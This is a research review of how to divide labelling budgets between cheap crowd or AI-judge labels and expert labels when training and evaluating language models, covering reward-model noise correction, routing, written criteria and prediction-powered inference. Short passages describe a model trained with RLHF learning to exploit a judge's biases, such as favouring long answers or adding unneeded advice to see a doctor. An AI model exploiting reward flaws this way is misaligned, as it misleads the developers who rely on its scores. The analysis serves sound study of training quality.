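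Two features of the design limit how far a company can rely on these budget figures. First, the small model learned to label by training on 8,000 correct labels for each task, nearly twice as many as the largest budget in the table could buy, and the budgets exclude the cost of those labels. That is reasonable if the small model only represents a cheap rater, but a company building such a labeller would have to pay for its training. Second, the models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models know more, so the same regimes would probably occur at lower budgets on these questions. On harder professional questions, as difficult for a current model as these were for Llama-3, the budgets might be similar.

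### When people supply the labels

Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels all came from a model, and a crowd's errors may be easier or harder to overcome than a model's. Later studies test parts of the result with human labels.

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared human labels with cheaper labels from an AI judge. The researchers used the labels to train four pretrained models to classify tweets, then scored the models by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With 1,497 labels of either kind, human labels gave scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than AI labels. Using 11,451 AI labels, 7.6 times the number of human labels, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

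So the exchange rate was above 7.6, but all the AI labels together, including a test to choose the best judge, cost less than $0.70. The 1,497 human labels would cost about $750 at the generalist's price of $0.50 each. AI labels are clearly better for someone with $100 to spend. But $750 is not much for a company that needs the last one or two points, and no amount of spending on AI labels in this test would have gained those points.

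A more radical possibility is to buy no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it rules out contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both being correct. Training on the resulting labels gave these accuracies:

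| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% with crowd labels |

The crowd labels came from real people, one per preference pair. In another task, five people tried to tell which of two blog posts a man had written and were right 60% of the time. The model's own labels led to 80% accuracy, the same as correct labels. If a pretrained model is already better than the raters, their labels can limit its accuracy.

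Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared the model's own labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The model's own labels worked substantially better. Under the formula for random errors, the two sets should have been equally useful, so the error rate of a set of labels doesn't by itself determine how much a pretrained model learns from them.

The researchers then trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. If so, careful human labels were still useful for questions whose answers people could check.

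A model can't infer what a developer wants if nothing in its training hints at it. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than chance. A hospital's own rules for when a chatbot must refer a patient to a doctor might pose a similar problem, so someone who knows the rules would have to label examples or write the rules down.

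A model can also settle on the wrong idea when several are available. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only on easy questions. Adding a note that someone agreed with one of two mathematical solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Nearly all the methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when prompted for factual accuracy. Combining methods only partly helped.

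These failures suggest that a small number of expert labels should cover items where the truth and the more obvious feature would lead to opposite labels. If every true statement in a set of labels also sounds agreeable, the model can't learn from the labels which property counts. A few dozen items where the two conflict may be more useful than thousands where they coincide. Canavan and colleagues warn that without any correct labels for the real task, a developer might not notice that the model had learned the wrong thing.

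### Demonstrations or preferences

Besides choosing between cheap and expert labels, a company can divide its budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran over 1,000 training experiments on models that wrote summaries, helpful answers, replies to detailed instructions and solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained on demonstrations first and then on preference pairs, mostly with DPO, using 100 to 20,000 examples in total.

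Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix included a larger share of preference pairs, often about three quarters. The split could matter more than the total number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often gave only the final answer to a problem, and DPO penalises large departures from the model's starting behaviour, so preference pairs alone did not teach it to write out its steps in the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Giving less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations solved the problem and improved results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. The demonstrations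 probably taught the form of an answer more than its content, much as two examples in the prompt did in Mallen and Belrose's work.

Those comparisons assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. The researchers estimate that the ratio of demonstration cost to preference cost is about 2 to 1 for text from GPT-4o and between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 for people. They also simulated ratios from 10 to 1 down to 1 to 5. It was usually still worthwhile to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on preferences, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper. The ratio for expert work can be near the top of that range. If a scientist charges $90 an hour and takes an hour and a half to write an ideal answer, the answer costs $135, nine times the price of a careful $15 preference label.

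*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exact split matters less than this may suggest. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best result. The range of good splits generally widened as models grew or demonstrations became more expensive. It also remained wide when the researchers replaced DPO with a method that scores the model's new answers during training.

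A 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split gives 80% accuracy, a split that gives 72% still counts as good, and many companies would pay a lot for those eight points. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the range of good splits also widens with size partly because 10% of a higher score is a bigger allowance.

They recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, keeping those within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the midpoint of that range on the large model. In their tests, the split chosen with a 5% tolerance was also within 5% of the best on the larger model 94.3% of the time. With a 10% tolerance, the figure was 97.1%. This saves computing but can't save much labelling, because testing splits from all demonstrations to all preferences at the full budget requires buying a full budget's worth of each. The procedure suits a company that already has both kinds of data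 from an earlier project or can learn enough from a smaller pilot.

Neither study varied label accuracy, so it is unclear whether experts are more useful writing demonstrations or judging pairs when generalists or an AI judge can do the other job.

### Correct answers or preferences

Once a model has produced answers to a question, an expert can either work out the correct answer or just mark which of two model answers is better. The comparison is quicker, but it doesn't show when both answers are wrong.

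Dong, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat the judgements that a company hasn't bought as missing data. Their method learns which items should receive a correct answer and which a preference, and aims to make the final estimate as precise as possible for the money spent. They prove that the estimate becomes optimal as the data grow and remains reliable even if the auxiliary models are poor. The method estimates quantities about a whole population of items, such as an average, so its best split may not be the best one for training a chatbot with RLHF, where a few badly judged kinds of answer can cause most of the harm.

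## How can a few expert labels make many cheap labels more useful?

A company can use expert labels both to train a model on individual items and to learn about the cheap labels it has already bought. A few hundred expert labels can show how often cheap labels of a certain kind are wrong, or serve as examples for an AI judge. The company can also save its experts for the items where cheap labels are least reliable, or have them write rules for the judge to follow. In all these cases, the experts' work, including their mistakes, affects thousands of labels that no expert has seen.

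### Correcting each label for its own error rate

Angluin and Laird's learner could estimate the error rate from noisy labels alone because the rate was the same for every item. This doesn't work when the rate varies between items. Suppose users approve 70% of a medical chatbot's answers about drug interactions. All of the answers could be good, with users wrongly rejecting 30% of them. Or only half could be good, with users approving 90% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, which also gives 70%. More votes from the same users would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

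*CleanRM* uses a small set of trusted, or "clean", labels to tell such cases apart. It gives each answer two error rates. The first, μ, is the probability that a rater calls the answer bad if it is good, and ν is the probability that a rater calls it good if it is bad. The method has five steps:

1. A small neural network reads each answer and estimates μ and ν for it.
2. A program converts the recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true label, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
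3. The program compares these estimates with the clean labels. It uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. A match costs more if the two labels differ or if the two answers have little in common.
4. Training adjusts the network to lower the total cost of matching.
5. A reward model then learns from the noisy labels, with a loss that corrects for the estimated error rates.

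The corrected loss depends on which label the rater gave:

label "good": ((1 − ν) × loss on "good" − μ × loss on "bad") / (1 − μ − ν)

label "bad": ((1 − μ) × loss on "bad" − ν × loss on "good") / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ and ν are equal, this is the same as the earlier correction for preference pairs. Suppose instead that raters reject 10% of good answers and accept 30% of bad ones, and the reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of being good. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is "good" and 1.61 if it is "bad". The corrected losses are −0.01 and 2.30. If the answer is good, raters label it "good" 90% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.22, which equals the ordinary loss for a correct label. If the answer is bad, the average is 0.3 × (−0.01) + 0.7 × 2.30 = 1.61, which also equals the ordinary loss for a correct label.

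The researchers tested this on three public data sets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's scores explain. R² is negative when the scores predict the true labels worse than a constant guess would.

| Method | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
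|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best method without clean labels | None | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best earlier method with clean labels | 5% | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 5% | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from handling the noise sensibly, which a company can do without buying any clean labels. The clean labels and the new method together added 0.03 to 0.06. That gain required a separate rate for each answer, since the same loss with one rate for all answers reached only 0.10 on HelpSteer.

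The clean set could also be smaller than 5% of the training labels. On UltraFeedback, results stopped improving at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training labels. Extra clean labels made a clear difference when 15% of labels were wrong, but almost none when 5% were. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they helped somewhat at moderate noise but hardly at all when 20% of labels were wrong. R² stayed above 0.80 even at that noise level with only a fifth of the clean set. The data set has a little over 30,000 dialogues, so a fifth of the clean set is roughly 300 labels, which would cost $4,500 at $15 each.

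The better reward model also produced a safer chatbot. After RLHF with this reward model, a Qwen model scored 0.515 on a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, compared with 0.287 using a reward model trained on uncorrected labels and 0.443 using the best earlier method.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because a program added the noise and the "clean" labels were the data sets' own, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. The results don't show that 300 labels from doctors can correct the mistakes of a real crowd. The method also requires μ + ν to be below 1, which means that raters must approve good answers more often than bad ones. If they approve persuasive wrong answers more often than dull correct ones, the method can't correct for that. The proof that the method finds the right error rates assumes that every noisy item has both good and bad close neighbours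 in the clean set, which 300 labels can't provide for rare questions.

### Learning which raters to trust

A company that knows who gave each label can estimate error rates by rater instead of by item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this without any clean labels. Each rater has a reliability β between 0 and 1, and the method treats a label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K options:

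probability of the recorded label = β × model's probability for that label + (1 − β) / K.

Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a comment is abusive, and a rater marks it as harmless. If the rater's β is 0.9, the formula gives this label a probability of 0.095, which is low enough for the label to change the model a good deal. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.455, because someone who mostly guesses will often disagree. The label changes the model's prediction about 43 times as strongly when β is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

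Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on real crowd labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and the tone of film reviews. It beat the best available alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. Like Khetan and colleagues' method, it works with one label per item, so a company needn't pay for several labels on the same item. But the tests used only the most and least accurate raters from each crowd. Skill varies less in an ordinary crowd, so the gain would probably be smaller.

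Like Dawid and Skene's method, REALM can go wrong when most raters share a misconception. A company could guard against this by adding its experts as raters and fixing their β close to 1. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not try this. A few hundred expert labels might have little influence among 60,000 others unless the company gave them extra weight.

### Sending experts the doubtful items

*Routing* means that the cheap source labels every item and experts relabel only some of them. Its value depends on how well the company can predict which cheap labels are wrong. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs. It is wrong on 40% of the 10,000 pairs it flags as doubtful and on 5% of the rest, or 8.5% overall. If experts with a 5% error rate relabel 10,000 pairs at random, the overall error rate falls to 8.15%. If they relabel the 10,000 doubtful pairs instead, it falls to 5%, a reduction ten times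 as large.

The uncertainty sampling that Mallen and Belrose tried works on this principle, but Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a fuller system for preference pairs:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following written instructions and a few examples.
2. A reward model learns from these labels. For each pair, a program then computes the margin, which is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser.
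3. The program ranks the pairs by margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A margin near or below zero means that the label doesn't fit.
4. The program looks for the point where the high margins begin to fall away. If that happens at +3, it reverses the labels of pairs with margins below −3 without asking anyone. People label pairs from −3 upwards.
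5. A new reward model learns from the human labels and from the AI labels with comfortable margins. The human labels appear several times in the training data so that the AI labels don't swamp them.
6. The process repeats for several rounds, and the last reward model labels the whole data set.

Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of the data. People labelled about a quarter of the pairs in that subset, which was 6% of all pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. They then trained chatbots with DPO on the resulting labels and measured how often each chatbot beat the same model before preference training.

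| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI labels, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI labels, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels did better than a full set of human labels. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method left out many noisy pairs, a plausible explanation for HH-RLHF.

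The benefit of human labels depended on how the system used them. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, people labelled 5% of the data over five rounds, and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7%. The system repeated the human labels and left out doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, the same amount of human work raised accuracy to only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% after five rounds with no human labels. A company that simply mixes a few expert labels into a large cheap data set may therefore gain almost no accuracy from them.

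The accuracy figures for HH-RLHF are somewhat suspect. Xu and colleagues reached 91.8% after relabelling the full data set, while the small reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF got 68.1% on its test pairs. Model size seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two tests probably used different pairs or labels. If Xu and colleagues' test data was cleaner than ordinary feedback, their method may save less in practice. The human labels also came from the data sets' original raters, not from specialists.

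If the 6% does hold for expert work, labelling 100,000 pairs at the earlier prices would cost $900 for the AI judge and $90,000 for 6,000 expert labels, compared with $1.5 million for expert labels on every pair. Experts account for 99% of the smaller total. A stronger AI judge might not reduce that total much, because GPT-4o mini began 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and was only 0.4 points behind once people had labelled 10% of the pairs.

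### When the cheap source is confidently wrong

Routing sends experts the pairs that look doubtful, so they don't see the errors in pairs that look easy to the judge. In the example with 100,000 pairs, experts cut the error rate from 8.5% to 5%, but 90% of the remaining errors were in those easy pairs. If those errors follow a pattern, a model trained with RLHF can learn to exploit it.

Suppose an AI judge favours long answers, even when they are wrong. The reward model trained on its labels learns to score long answers higher. Pairs in which the judge chose a long wrong answer then get large positive margins, so the system keeps those labels and trains on them again without human review. Where the judge correctly chose a short answer over a long one, the margin may be strongly negative, and the system may reverse the correct label, also without human review.

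To check for this, Xu and colleagues have users review a small sample of the high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. Users revise the judge's instructions if they often disagree with it. This would catch a judge that was wrong about the whole task. But with 100,000 pairs, the sample has fewer than 100. If the judge is confidently wrong about a topic that makes up 1% of those pairs, even a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing the topic. If the sample contains only one such pair, the error will look like an isolated mistake.

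A company with 6,000 expert labels budgeted for routing could use 600 of them to check a random sample of the confident pairs, as in an expert audit. It would expect to find about six errors of this kind, and the chance of finding none would be 0.2%. The company should draw a new sample after each round, because a new reward model can be confident about different pairs.

Sending an item to an expert only when people disagree about it has the same weakness. In *Cost-efficient Crowdsourcing for Span-based Sequence Labeling*, Wang, Huang and colleagues had crowd workers mark names or expressions of opinion in sentences. If the workers agreed closely enough, their majority answer became the reference; otherwise, an expert supplied it. The system scored each worker against these references and gave more sentences to those with high scores. In simulations, it saved up to 66% of the cost of having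 an expert check every sentence, with almost no loss of quality.

As in medical adjudication, the expert never sees a mistake that most workers share. This system also gives a low score and less future work to the worker who got the sentence right. Over time, it could remove the people most likely to notice the crowd's mistakes. The simulation was poorly suited to detecting this problem because a program generated many of the workers' errors by shifting, stretching or shrinking the expert's marks. Real workers are more likely to misread the same sentence in the same way.

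### Guiding an AI judge with human examples

With routing, people still correct items one at a time. In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues instead used human labels mainly to teach AI judges how to handle similar cases. They began with public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, and over 99% of the pairs included text written by language models.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million labelled pairs. For each pair, a language model described the task, the qualities a good answer should have, and how to decide between the two answers. Human annotators used these notes to label some of the pairs. A reward model trained on AI labels was then tested on the human-labelled pairs. For each pair it got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. The system retrieved fewer for pairs the reward model got right, and fewest where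 the model was most confident. AI judges labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs included in their instructions as examples.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model on human-labelled pairs alone. They then kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the AI judges. About 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained after the whole process.

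In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unselected pairs, and the resulting reward model was no better than the one they started with. They also compared ways of selecting pairs during the first stage, using average scores over several tests of reward models.

| How the pairs were chosen | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 70.0 | 72.2 |
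| AI judges and a reward model, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI judges guided by human labels | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with winner and loser swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added about five points, or nearly nine with the swapped pairs. Part of this gain came from training on the human-labelled pairs themselves. A single-round test separates the effects better. Selection by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 more, and selection by people added 2.3.

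The quality of the human labels depended heavily on working conditions. The starting score was 71.0, and labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points. The same annotators' labels raised it by 1.1 points when they also had the notes about each pair, and by 3.2 when they had search engines, AI assistants and detailed rules as well. Liu and colleagues used a different set of pairs for each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The extra gain from the notes is therefore uncertain, but the further gain from the tools and rules is too large to dismiss. Better instructions and tools can evidently make ordinary raters much more useful before a company hires any experts.

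Liu and colleagues put the cost of each human label at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Over nine months, that comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, costing between $8,000 and $84,000. The true cost was somewhat higher because some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay.

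These prices are for annotators who are not specialists. Liu and colleagues say that their annotators could not judge some pairs that needed specialist knowledge, and that the only practical alternative to paying experts for those pairs was to use AI models with tools. Their results therefore show that a modest number of careful human labels can improve millions of cheap ones, but they don't show that a modest number of expert labels would do the same in medicine or law.

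Liu and colleagues also suggest how to divide a $50,000 budget when each pair costs $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for automatic selection. In their example, half the budget buys 50,000 human labels and the other half buys 500,000 guided labels and several million automatic selections, but the guided labels alone would cost $25,000. The budget could instead cover 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million automatic selections. If expert labels cost $15 each, the $25,000 for human labels would buy only about 1,670. They did not test whether so few labels could guide the AI judges.

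The pipeline can also spread a bias: if the human labels undervalue some kind of answer, the reward model trained on them will reject good examples of it across millions of pairs. People checked a sample of the second stage's decisions and agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. But language models had written the notes that annotators followed, so the "human" labels may already have contained some of the models' preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines can miss minority preferences. Annotators also discarded pairs they could not decide, and some of those may have been the ones for which a company would most want an expert.

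### Having experts write the criteria

Experts can also explain how they judge, so that an AI judge can apply the same standards to any number of answers. For example, besides labeling which treatment plan they prefer, a doctor might add the criterion that a safe plan must include checking for kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a way to produce such criteria. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in the result. Their process has several stages:

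1. Senior experts judge real AI answers in interviews and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their minds.
2. A small team looks for reasoning that recurs across the interviews and turns it into written standards with fixed categories.
3. Other experts label a set of answers by these standards. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites it.
4. The team then freezes the standards and adjusts the AI judge until it matches the expert labels about as well as experts match each other, or stops improving.
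5. The judge takes a final test on answers that played no part in the adjustments.

They tried this on AI answers about the news. One set of standards sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and marks state-controlled outlets. A formula turns these judgements into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer. Another set covers political neutrality, with different rules for different questions. For example, if a user asks for the case for one side, an answer that makes that case counts as neutral.

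On new items, two experts agreed well about the type of source (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83) and fairly well about state control (0.69) and neutrality (0.72). The judge's F1 scores against the experts' agreed labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to design their own judges of source quality. The agents received a short description of the task and some example answers, and could revise their work once.

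| Agreement with experts | Judge with expert standards | Claude Code's own judge | Codex's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert standards clearly helped, but the comparison favoured them. The experts' own categories determined which sources counted as bad, and the agents had not been told what they were. The winning judge had also been repeatedly adjusted against about 230 expert-labelled sources, while the agents had no labels, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the criteria and how much from the labels. Even the winning judge ranked whole answers only moderately well, and that ranking matters most for training.

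### An hour of criteria or an hour of labels?

Neither Goldfarb and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared equal amounts of expert time spent relabeling answers and writing criteria, but writing criteria could remove more errors. In 40 hours, an expert who takes ten minutes per label can relabel 240 answers. If an AI judge was wrong on 40% of those and the expert is wrong on 5%, relabeling removes 84 errors. If the expert instead spent the 40 hours writing criteria that lowered the judge's error rate on 100,000 answers from 20% to 19.9%, that would remove 100 errors.

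The advantage of criteria depends on how many answers need labels. With only 1,000, the criteria would have to cut the error rate from 20% to below 11.6% to beat direct relabelling. The calculation also somewhat understates the value of labels, because the company could use the same 240 as examples for the judge, or to estimate where the judge makes mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' test, examples improved AI selection by 0.9 points. The notes that improved their human labels were more like criteria, but language models wrote the notes and people applied them.

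Written criteria are likely to help most when experts can state what they look for. A pharmacist can list dangerous drug combinations, but an experienced editor may recognise a misleading paragraph without being able to give a rule for identifying others. For judgements like the editor's, labelled examples may convey more than written criteria.

A bad criterion can also do more damage than a bad label because the judge applies it to every answer. Suppose a doctor writes that a good answer "advises the user to see a doctor when appropriate", and the judge rewards any answer that includes the advice. RLHF will then teach the chatbot to give that advice even when it isn't needed, such as in answers about hiccups. More AI labels under the same criterion would reinforce the habit. An expert who read a few dozen of the chatbot's new answers and judged their overall quality would notice it quickly.

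Experts who write criteria still need to label some answers. In Goldfarb and colleagues' process, expert labels showed which standards were ambiguous before the judge applied them at scale. A company starting from nothing could do the same on a smaller scale by having experts spend a day or two drafting criteria and the next few days labeling answers to test the draft. More time on the criteria is worthwhile if the judge's remaining errors share a cause that an expert can put into words. Otherwise, the company should spend that time on labels.

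## How should a budget for measuring a model be split?

A company also needs labels to measure how good its models are, and an error the labels share is more certain to do harm there than in training. A pretrained model may learn only part of a labeller's pattern of mistakes, as Burns and colleagues found. But a test score is an average of labels, so it includes the full bias they share.

Cheap labels may be enough for choosing between two models, because an error that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change which model comes first. Measuring how good either model is takes at least some expert labels.

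### Which of two models is better?

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to choose between two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, such as reward models that pick the better of two answers. With a fixed number of labels, a tester can label each item once, or collect several labels on each of fewer items and keep the majority answer. The tester then chooses the classifier that agrees with more of the resulting labels. Dorner and Hardt proved that if the budget is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of choosing the more accurate classifier.

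As in training, label errors shrink the measured gap between the two classifiers to 1 − 2η times its true size. Taking the majority of three votes per item widens the measured gap by a factor of at most 1.5. Spreading the same labels over three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Suppose two classifiers are right 80% and 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and raters are wrong 30% of the time. With 3,000 labels, the tester picks the better classifier about 98% of the time if each label goes to a separate item, and about 95% of the time if 1,000 items get three votes each.

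This arithmetic is only suggestive. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong choice falls as the sample grows. Because the proof covers only large samples, Dorner and Hardt also had a computer check nearly five billion combinations of sample size, accuracy and label quality. The only exceptions to the result were tiny differences that they attributed to rounding. Cramér's theorem also shows that a test set can support more comparisons than Hoeffding's inequality suggests. With 1,500 labels that are right 75% of the time, and a best classifier ten points ahead of the rest, Cramér's theorem guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 classifiers, while Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee that even for two.

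The theorem requires independent votes that are right more often than wrong on every item. Labels must also be at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. The second condition can fail if the worse classifier was trained on part of the test set, including its wrong labels.

Suppose only the better classifier is right on 10% of items, where labels are 70% accurate, and only the worse one is right on another 8%, where labels are 85% accurate. The better classifier gains 10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 4 points from its items, while the worse one gains 8 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 5.6 points. The worse classifier therefore looks better, and adding items makes that wrong result more certain. The company would need nine votes per item to put the better classifier slightly ahead.

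The last condition is that, when items differ in difficulty, extra votes must not improve the labels mainly on items that only the better classifier gets right, because voting would then favour that classifier.

Dorner and Hardt make two further exceptions, for items that are expensive to obtain and for testers who need an exact score. For example, if a classifier is right 90% of the time and 30% of labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy with single labels is 66%. Dorner and Hardt leave open whether the result holds for more than two categories, or against a scheme that collects a third label only when the first two disagree.

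### Correcting cheap labels with expert ones

A company that needs the score itself can use *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

1. The cheap source labels a large number of items, and the company takes the average.
2. The company runs an expert audit on a small random sample of items. For each one, it subtracts the cheap label from the expert label. The result is the *correction*.
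3. The company adds the average correction to the average from step 1.

Suppose an AI judge approves 50% of a chatbot's answers. Experts check a random sample and disagree with the judge on 10% of the sampled answers, all of which the judge approved and the experts rejected. If we count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the correction is −1 for those answers and 0 for the rest, which averages −0.1. The estimated score is therefore 40%.

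This works even if the judge is inaccurate. A worse judge makes the corrections larger or more varied, so the estimate is less precise, but on average it still equals the score that experts would have given. The sample has to be random, though, and any mistakes that the experts share remain in the result.

The method is more precise than using the expert labels alone if the corrections vary less than those labels do. In the example, the experts' labels have a standard deviation, or *spread*, of 0.49, and the corrections have a spread of 0.3.

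Many companies already collect the expert labels they would need to correct an AI judge's average rating. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers compare the judge with experts on a sample, declare the agreement good enough, and then use only the judge's ratings. If they chose the sample at random, they can use its expert ratings to make the correction.

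### The best ratio of expert to cheap labels

Let N be the number of cheap labels at price c, and M the number of expert labels at price d. Let s be the spread of the cheap labels and r the spread of the corrections. If the two samples are separate, the variance of the estimate is

s²/N + r²/M.

One more dollar of cheap labels buys 1/c of them and lowers the variance by about s²/(cN²). One more dollar of expert labels lowers it by about r²/(dM²). If one of these were larger, the company could gain by moving money towards it, so at the best split they are equal. Rearranging gives

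M/N = (r/s) × √(c/d).

With r = 0.3, s = 0.5 and a cost ratio of 100, this is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Experts supply 6 labels for every 100 cheap ones, or about 6% of the total. But those 6 cost as much as 600 cheap labels, so they use 86% of the budget. The table shows the split for a $3,000 budget if an expert label costs $15 and a cheap one $0.15.

| Plan | Expert labels | Cheap labels | Typical error |
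|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels only | 0 | 20,000 | 10.0 points |
| Expert labels only | 200 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Both, at the best ratio | 171 | 2,857 | 2.5 points |

The combined plan has about half the variance of the expert-only plan. Matching it with expert labels alone would cost nearly $6,000.

As cheap labels get cheaper, a larger share of the budget should go to experts. At the earlier price of $0.009 for an AI judge's label, an expert label costs about 1,700 times as much, and experts should get 96% of the budget. A few dollars then buy so many cheap labels that nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the experts' corrections.

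A company has to estimate the spreads before it can use the formula, but moderate mistakes in those estimates make little difference. Using half the best ratio, with 150 expert labels and 5,000 cheap ones, raises the typical error by less than a tenth of a point.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a slightly different rule for the case in which every item gets a cheap label and some also get an expert one. The best share of items to send to experts is

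√((c/d) × D/(V − D)),

where V is the variance of the expert labels and D is the average squared difference between an expert label and a cheap one. For yes-or-no labels, D is simply how often the two disagree. In the example, D is 0.1 and V is 0.24, so experts should label about 8% of the items, and the typical error is again about 2.5 points.

At a cost ratio of 100, their rule is to buy only expert labels when D is more than 99% of V. Whether that happens depends on the model under test as well as on the judge. A judge that disagrees with experts 10% of the time is useful if 40% of a chatbot's answers are good, but it is no use to this version of the method if 90% are good, because V falls to 0.09, which is below the disagreement rate of 0.10.

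A refinement multiplies every cheap label by a weight, which is near zero if the labels are uninformative. This avoids the risk of doing worse than with experts alone. With the best weight and unlimited cheap labels, the company needs only 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as it would without cheap ones, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of label. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.7 and experts alone would have to give 200 ratings. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 expert ratings are enough, and more AI ratings can reduce that number only to 60.

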